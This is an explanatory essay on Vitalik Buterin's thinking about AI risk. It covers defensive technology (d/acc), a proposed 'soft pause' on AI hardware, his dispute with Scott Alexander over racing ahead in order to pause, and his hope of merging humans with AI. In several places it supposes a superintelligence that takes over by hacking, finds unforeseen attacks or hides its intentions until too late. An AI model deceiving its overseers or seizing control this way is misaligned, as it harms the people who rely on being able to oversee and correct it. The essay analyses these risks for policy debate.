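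That reply is too generous to d/acc, because it is unusually easy to claim that a technology meets d/acc's central test and hard to check the claim. Its scope has also grown. In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon, included a one-day d/acc summit, where Buterin spoke on the final panel with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. The themes listed for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) included longevity and decentralised AI as well as biodefence and security. Research on ageing may be worthwhile, but it doesn't clearly defend against any attack.

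The other common criticism is that none of this will be ready if superintelligence is five years away. Buterin replied that his timelines were very wide, with some probability on five years, some on 50 and some on 500, so he wanted people to prepare for all of them. Even in the five-year case, he said, people who want to delay AI need to know what they would use the extra time for. His reply is a good reason to fund defence, which he thought people could push 50 times harder, but it also implies that defence alone may come too late.

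### Whether AI favours attack

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, accepted Buterin's framework but thought AI probably favours attackers. According to Wiblin's summary in the interview, Dai argued that AI will speed up research in every field at once, and that a large enough advantage for attackers in even one field could cause human extinction.

Buterin replied that strong defence in one field can make up for weak defence in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he said it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more now than it did 1,000 years ago. He found it plausible that defence does reasonably well once technology reaches its limits. He worried more about the period before then, since sudden advances upset existing balances of power and tempt people to risk an attack.

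His history covers wars that left survivors, so it cannot settle Dai's point about extinction. Secure computers would not help people who had already caught an unstoppable plague, but they might stop someone from getting the means to make one. Buterin made a similar argument about AI, that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligence takes over by hacking.

Wiblin suggested that the answer depends on the target, because a machine can patch a software flaw almost as soon as another machine finds it, but nobody can patch the human body. Buterin thought part of the solution was for machines to stand between people and danger. His model was the crypto wallet, the program people use to hold and send coins. Some wallets already block known scam sites, simulate a payment before it happens and warn about unfamiliar recipients. In biology, he said, both attackers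 and defenders could make sudden leaps. Sewage tests tuned to COVID-19 would catch a modified version of it much more easily than an entirely new germ, and air filters might do little against advanced nanotechnology.

Buterin was most hopeful about software. If everyone had a perfect bug finder, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers would find nothing to exploit. The transition to that state is proving difficult, because attackers can use a new method on the day they learn it, while defenders have to replace old systems all over the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported in December that three American government bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical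 problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

When Buterin went on Doom Debates in August 2025, Liron Shapira argued that d/acc cannot stop a superintelligence. Filters and secure code block the attacks that people have thought of, but a superintelligence could search for one they have not. Buterin had addressed this in writing a month earlier, in his response to AI 2027, where he argued that if AI can design a new plague, slightly weaker AIs can help design and install the defences. This works as long as the defenders' AIs are only slightly weaker and do what their owners want. Buterin's own argument about runaway growth is a reason to doubt the first condition, and d/acc does little to ensure the second.

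### From state competence to a pause button

In 2024 Buterin had no firm proposal for slowing AI down. He thought the British government had a plausible approach, which was to regulate little at first while it learned to test models and built up expertise. People who favour a pause often say that governments can only act too early or too late, and that too late means everyone dies. Buterin answered that acting too early also does political harm, because a government that raises false alarms makes enemies of people whose support it will need later. But he admitted that nobody knows whether a clear warning will come before it is too late. He was open to slowing down specific sectors within the next decade if the need became clear.

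By January 2025 he had set out two proposals in the essay *d/acc*. The first was legal liability, which makes people pay for harm that their AI causes. According to the crypto news site Coinlive, he considered liability for users, for deployers who offer AI as a service, and for developers who build it. Buterin thought liability for users created the best incentives, since they decide what the AI does. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every company with a data centre or a biology laboratory a reason to pay for defence, which partly answers the funding objection. But liability deters people only from harm they could afford to pay for, and it could not be enforced after human extinction.

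He proposed a "soft pause" in case liability was not enough. Bitcoinist reported that it would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's hardware while leaving another's running.

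This is the sort of limited authority that Buterin could not describe to Wiblin a year earlier. Whoever holds it can't read anyone's data or choose a winner, and it doesn't affect laptops. Its weakness is that it needs all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and could demand something in return for signing. Governments would also have to get the chips into the hardware years before they needed them.

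How much time the pause would gain depends on how fast computing power had been growing. If it had been doubling every six months, a 90% cut would return it to its level 20 months earlier, and a 99% cut to its level 40 months earlier. Researchers would keep the better algorithms found since then, so AI would not go back that far.

### Four years, eight years or 400

Buterin's March 2026 debate with Verdon included about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down. According to a summary by the Chinese crypto outlet PANews, republished by Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, but thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He also doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. The summary does not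 give his exact words.

A rough calculation, which is not Buterin's, shows how someone could hold this view. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all those deaths from its first day. A four-year delay would then lead to 240 million preventable deaths, 3% of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than three percentage points, about a third of the risk Buterin estimated in 2024. Everyone now alive would die before a 400-year delay ended, so no reduction in risk could make it worthwhile for them. People who also count future generations would accept much longer delays.

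a16z crypto sums up the e/acc side of the debate as "go faster, progress is the only path forward", without giving Verdon's answer to the eight-year figure. Buterin's own doubt about whether humanity can choose may be the better objection. An eight-year path is no use as a goal if no company or country will slow down before its rivals do.

In July 2026 he wrote on X that he remained open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, according to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. He proposed that people with different views agree in advance on signs that AI had become dangerous, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. Agreeing on these signs addresses the lack of an alarm that he had described in 2024. The proposal also suits people who disagree about timelines, because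 someone who expects no crisis gives up little by agreeing to act if one comes. But a superintelligence that hid its intentions might produce no sign until it was too late.

### Racing ahead in order to pause

By late 2026 some people in AI safety wanted to buy time by another route, which Buterin opposed. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had criticised the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep open what he calls plan C, in which the companies most concerned with safety would race as far ahead as possible and pause just before AI became truly dangerous. They would use their lead to make it safe, then release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

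In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied in November that this amounts to openly trying to win the race for one's own side. He called Alexander one of his top five heroes and cited Alexander's earlier praise for "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. A head start in AI, Buterin argued, helps whoever has it, and every company can believe that it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported his prediction that if several laboratories followed the plan, they would see each other as threats and enter an arms race. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his argument.

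Alexander answered that racing was not his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. So both men want a negotiated pause, but they differ over what careful people should do while there isn't one.

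Buterin's alternative combines distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight with public access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Open weights would reduce the lead of companies with closed models, but they would give better tools to attackers as well as defenders everywhere, and nobody can recall weights after publishing them. A soft pause could still stop the data centres that run the largest models, but not copies people had already saved to run at home.

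## Merging humans with AI

Buterin wants people to use a delay in AI development to become superintelligent themselves, first with better tools, then with brain-computer interfaces and eventually by uploading their minds. This is the most speculative part of his programme.

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin argued for merging humans with AI because AI improves faster than humans do and will at some point be far ahead. Even if AI doesn't kill everyone and nobody uses it to set up a tyranny, he thinks people would still have no say in the future of the universe, because the AIs would be so much smarter. He compares people in that world to pets. He expects competition to push in this direction, since people who hand all their decisions to AI will beat those who insist on making their own.

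Buterin told Wiblin that if some superintelligence is going to run the world anyway, the question is "is it AI superintelligence, or is it human superintelligence?" He prefers human superintelligence because people would keep their power to make choices that matter. He also thinks it could prevent extinction and tyranny. He admitted that he might be totally wrong about the route and suggested exploring about ten routes at once.

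The claim about tyranny holds only if many people merge at about the same time. If a few people became superintelligent first, they would still have human ambitions, and nobody could resist them. Buterin's argument that a small lead can grow into a large one applies to enhanced people as much as to AIs.

### From drawing tools to uploading

Buterin described to Wiblin a "natural pipeline" from today's software to uploading:

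1. For a couple of years, developers build keyboard and mouse tools that people steer closely. Buterin had found that one prompt is often enough for a picture that only has to dazzle, but a picture for a specific purpose can take 20 rounds of corrections.
2. They add eye and ear tracking and a little brain scanning.
3. They move on to BCIs, which will probably contain AI models themselves.
4. People merge with AI and upload themselves, so that superintelligence grows out of humanity and is not an "alien organism" separate from it.

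In February 2024, in *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world*, he explained why he sees these as stages of one process. He ranked devices by how quickly information passes between the computer and the brain. An AI agent may work for hours without human input, while a chatbot user might wait 30 seconds for an answer. Photo editing tools can respond in a few hundred milliseconds. Eye tracking is faster still, and Buterin counted it as an early form of BCI because eye movements are closer to the brain, and less conscious, than hand movements. Chips under the skull are the fastest, and he said with some regret that they seemed significantly more powerful than devices worn outside the head. A trained person using one of the best chips could type about 60 words per minute by thought, around half the speed of an expert typist. He hoped that people would eventually be able to multiply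 eight-digit numbers, or recall a fact they had never learned, as easily as they remember which country they come from.

*My techno-optimism* describes much the same path to merging, but adds biological improvements to the brain and a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture. The architecture would split an AI into parts, such as one that makes plans and one that carries them out, and have people give feedback between them. Buterin thought this kind of cooperation might also make AI safer, because people who take part in every step have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI.

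Buterin wrote that BCIs could cut the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, but this would not speed up the person's thinking. If someone spends two seconds typing and reading and one second deciding, a perfect BCI removes only the first two seconds, making the exchange three times as fast. In the essay, he expects a superintelligence to think a thousand times faster than people. For such an AI, waiting one second for a human decision would be like a person waiting 17 minutes. Only uploading or a drastic change to the brain could remove that delay, so the plan depends on its last and most distant stage. Buterin told Habibian that this stage would require "way better neuroscience than we do now".

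### Open-source brains

Buterin told Wiblin that BCIs are one of the areas where closed source seems most dangerous to him, since the hardware reads people's minds. He asked whether people would want Microsoft and Google, or Huawei, to upload them. In the essay he wanted a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role, ahead of venture capital funds and companies with proprietary products.

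Open designs would let independent experts check what a BCI records and where it sends the data. They would do less for uploaded people, because whoever owns the computer running an uploaded person could pause, copy or alter them even if all the software were public. Uploaded people would therefore need to control their own hardware or have very strong legal protection.

The essay also addresses the worry that enhancement will give powerful people a further advantage. Buterin replied that a divide already exists between people who can use ChatGPT and people who cannot. But a chatbot is far cheaper and easier to supply than brain surgery, so the divide could become much wider if implants remain the most powerful BCIs.

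### Uploading before it was about AI

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2021, Buterin gave longevity as another reason for uploading. He hoped that people would gradually stop having to watch their parents and grandparents die, much as they have stopped getting lost in cities since smartphones arrived. When Fridman brought up brain-computer interfaces and digital immortality, Buterin answered that "we should just try all the parallel tracks", meaning research on keeping bodies healthy, on brain scanning and uploading, and on cryonics, which freezes people in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

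He also thought uploaded people could travel to the stars. His example was Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, about four light years away. A laser would accelerate each one at 10,000 times the acceleration of gravity, bringing it to a fifth of the speed of light in about ten minutes. That acceleration would crush a human body, but an uploaded mind could make the trip, which would take a little over 20 years.

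The case for uploading depends on an uploaded person being conscious. Buterin told Fridman that he sees consciousness as "a property of the algorithm", whatever physical structure runs it. If so, a computer that runs the same algorithm as a brain has the same kind of experience. If he is wrong, uploading replaces people with machines that only behave like them. He joked that an uploaded person could press Control + C and make ten copies. Fridman did not like the idea and asked whether life would lose its meaning without scarcity and death.

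Buterin compared the belief that death gives life meaning to an older belief that war gives meaning to nations. He said people gave up most such struggles and found substitutes, including competition between businesses and between political ideas. He expected substitutes for death to appear too, and pointed out that much in life ends without anyone dying. For example, he no longer talked regularly to anyone from his middle school.

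By 2024 AI had become the main reason. He told Habibian that a live backup would let someone survive a bomb by restarting elsewhere, and he described Starshot again. But he said the final goal was to avoid being "massively outcompeted" by superintelligent AI. He would prefer a universe filled with minds that think a million times faster than ours but remember being human to one filled with robots that have no consciousness.

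That comparison favours uploading more than Buterin's own view of consciousness supports. If consciousness belongs to the algorithm, some AIs might be conscious too, and a future without humans would not necessarily be without conscious beings. In the same interview, Buterin acknowledged that it would be hard to tell whether an AI is conscious. He said a being that talks about its inner experience normally gives good evidence of having one, but an AI trained on human writing might only be copying how people talk.

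Trying every route at once also works better for longevity research than for a contest with AI. If one approach to ageing fails, money and time are wasted, but the others can continue. If an independent superintelligence comes first, it may end every other project.

### Will BCIs arrive in time?

Wiblin told Buterin that merging with AI seemed like a false hope to him, because he thought dangerous AI with no human component might well exist within five or ten years and brain-computer interfaces would take longer. Buterin didn't respond to this objection, only to a second one that Wiblin raised at the same time.

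Buterin's forecast to Habibian a few weeks earlier suggests what he might have said. He was 95% confident that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and transforms the world, would come between 2030 and 2200. His median was around 2060 or the late 2050s. A year before, his range had started in 2027, but he moved the start to 2030 because progress seemed slow.

He reached this range by combining two methods that give different results. The first treats both evolution and AI training as stirring a soup of computation until something intelligent comes out. He recalled an article estimating that this would take between 10^25 and 10^55 operations to produce human-level intelligence. AI in 2024 was at about 10^25, and he thought 10^40 might be possible near the end of the century. That is only halfway through the range of exponents, so this method leaves the date very uncertain.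 The second method compared how far AI still had to go with its progress over the previous 20 years, and suggested superhuman AI before 2040. He trusted it less because part of that progress came from the one-time jump in spending that he also described to Wiblin.

Buterin's earlier median of 2060 would give BCIs more than 30 years to develop. His timelines have since shortened and AI progress has sped up, but merging still needs a breakthrough in neuroscience, so Wiblin's objection is stronger now than when he made it. Working on merging during a pause might still be worthwhile, but it cannot replace the pause.

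Buterin had a more modest case for starting early. He told Wiblin that people who build tools for human-AI cooperation are much less likely to cause harm than people racing to build a "silicon god", even if merging never works. In the essay he added that working on merging gives AI developers something to build, whereas AI safety advocates mostly tell them to stop. He also suggested that a large BCI industry, with billions of dollars behind it, would have a commercial reason to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind. Such an industry might help win support for limits on separate AI, though its products would use AI models and benefit from better ones.

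### The bird and the aeroplane

Wiblin's other objection was that a human part would only get in the way, as a bird would if someone built an aeroplane around it to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. He thought a brain would burden a superintelligence in the same way, since nobody designed the brain to work with machines.

Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, so engineers can treat it as a mathematical problem and make progress with almost no knowledge of society. He said success among people often depends on politics, which is much harder to define. He cited Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people needed to deceive one another and detect deception. He added that developers are already building the aeroplane around a bird, because they train AI on terabytes of human-made text and video.

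The point about training only weakly supports his argument. Developers need the recordings to train the AI, but they do not need to attach a living person to the finished AI.

The point about specification is stronger. Where nobody can write down what a good result looks like, people have to keep judging the results, and judgement is also where METR found AI weakest in 2026. This gives people a useful role for now, but each judgement they make can become training data for an AI that needs less human judgement. Buterin claimed only that intelligence might plausibly be an exception, and then asked how competition would affect this in the longer run.

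### Competition after uploading

Wiblin argued that the pressure that forces companies and countries to adopt AI will also force them to remove the human part once it slows them down. This was hard for Buterin to deny, because his fear that people will become pets depends on the same pressure. He conceded much of the objection when he brought up *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson imagines an economy where most workers are uploaded humans.

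The problem in Hanson's world is copying, which Buterin had joked about in 2021. An uploaded worker who earns a little more than the computer costs to run can spend the surplus on leisure or on making a copy. Even if nearly everyone chooses leisure, the few who copy themselves and their copies will eventually make up most of the population. The extra workers push wages down until they barely cover the cost of computing. Buterin compared the result to the lives of factory workers in the early 19th century. He feared it could get worse, because if consciousness uses computing power without earning anything, the minds that survive may be less and less conscious.

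He called this a real fear and said that in such a world his first instinct might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light and stay ahead of everyone else. That might save him, but it would not help most people, so it does not answer Wiblin's objection. Merging changes who competes without ending the competition, and uploaded people could lose the human qualities that uploading was meant to preserve.

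Wiblin thought the main question was whether anyone could ban AI that has no human part, which he called a heavy lift. Buterin did not say how to ban it. The ban is especially difficult for him because his essay argued for going beyond ordinary tools on the grounds that only a world government could stop every small group with a few graphics chips from building a superintelligence. If that is true, only a world government could make sure that every superintelligence had a human in it, and he proposed merging partly to avoid needing such a government.

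### Would being a pet be so bad?

Wiblin also doubted that a future in which humans had no power would be terrible. He had enjoyed his childhood, when his parents kept him safe and he understood little of what they did. He could imagine adjusting to a life of play while superior beings did the work.

Buterin accepted that people differ on this, but said many clearly prefer the hard life of a lion to the peaceful life of a sheep. He said people with more than $10 million could retire and pay for surroundings that make them feel like kings, yet many keep working. Wiblin replied that ambitious people get more attention in the news, and that plenty of others are happy with a quiet family life. He then conceded that a minority might be enough, since they would be the ones to pursue merging. Buterin agreed, and wanted to know more about what people think, including how they would feel about never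 having an impact again.

Buterin's reply rebuts the idea that comfort would satisfy everyone, but it doesn't show that people need superintelligence to strive. He had told Fridman that business and politics could replace war as a source of meaning, so people in a well-run AI world might find substitutes for governing it. He also told Fridman that school is "very totalitarian" but "a bit of a post-scarcity utopia", because pupils don't have to provide for themselves, and he recognized that it is in some ways easier to have others make every decision.

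A stronger reason to reject the life of a pet is that it depends on the owner staying kind. Buterin came closer to this argument in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (March 2026), where he considered a future in which AI does all the work and everyone receives a basic income. He said people could be sure of getting the money only if they assumed the political system was benevolent. He also repeated that people want a role in the world, not just to consume.

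### Agency without uploading

In that piece Buterin did not mention BCIs or uploading. He asked for AI that is "a bicycle for the mind" and not a car in which the passenger falls asleep. Users could correct an AI continuously, and it would adapt to their feedback. Agents with access to money would need limits on what they can do alone, and a person, or possibly a second AI model, would confirm riskier actions. He admitted that this kind of AI is harder to scale quickly, which again gives an advantage to companies that leave people out.

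Buterin returned to agency in May, when he and colleagues talked about the changing relationship between people and AI. According to a16z's summary, which does not quote him, they discussed the risk of relying too much on automated systems, and why active learning and independent thinking may matter more as AI improves. They also discussed "sanctuary technology", which the summary describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency. Blockchain Commons, which works on digital identity, traces the term to Buterin's X post of 3 March. Ten days later, the Ethereum Foundation adopted the idea in a mandate.

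These proposals correspond to the first stage of the path he described to Wiblin, and people can use them without waiting for advances in neuroscience. They can help someone keep skills and habits of judgement that would fade with a fully automatic assistant. But they are still tools that people use with their hands, and Buterin wrote in 2023 that no combination of people and such tools could hold its own against a superintelligence.
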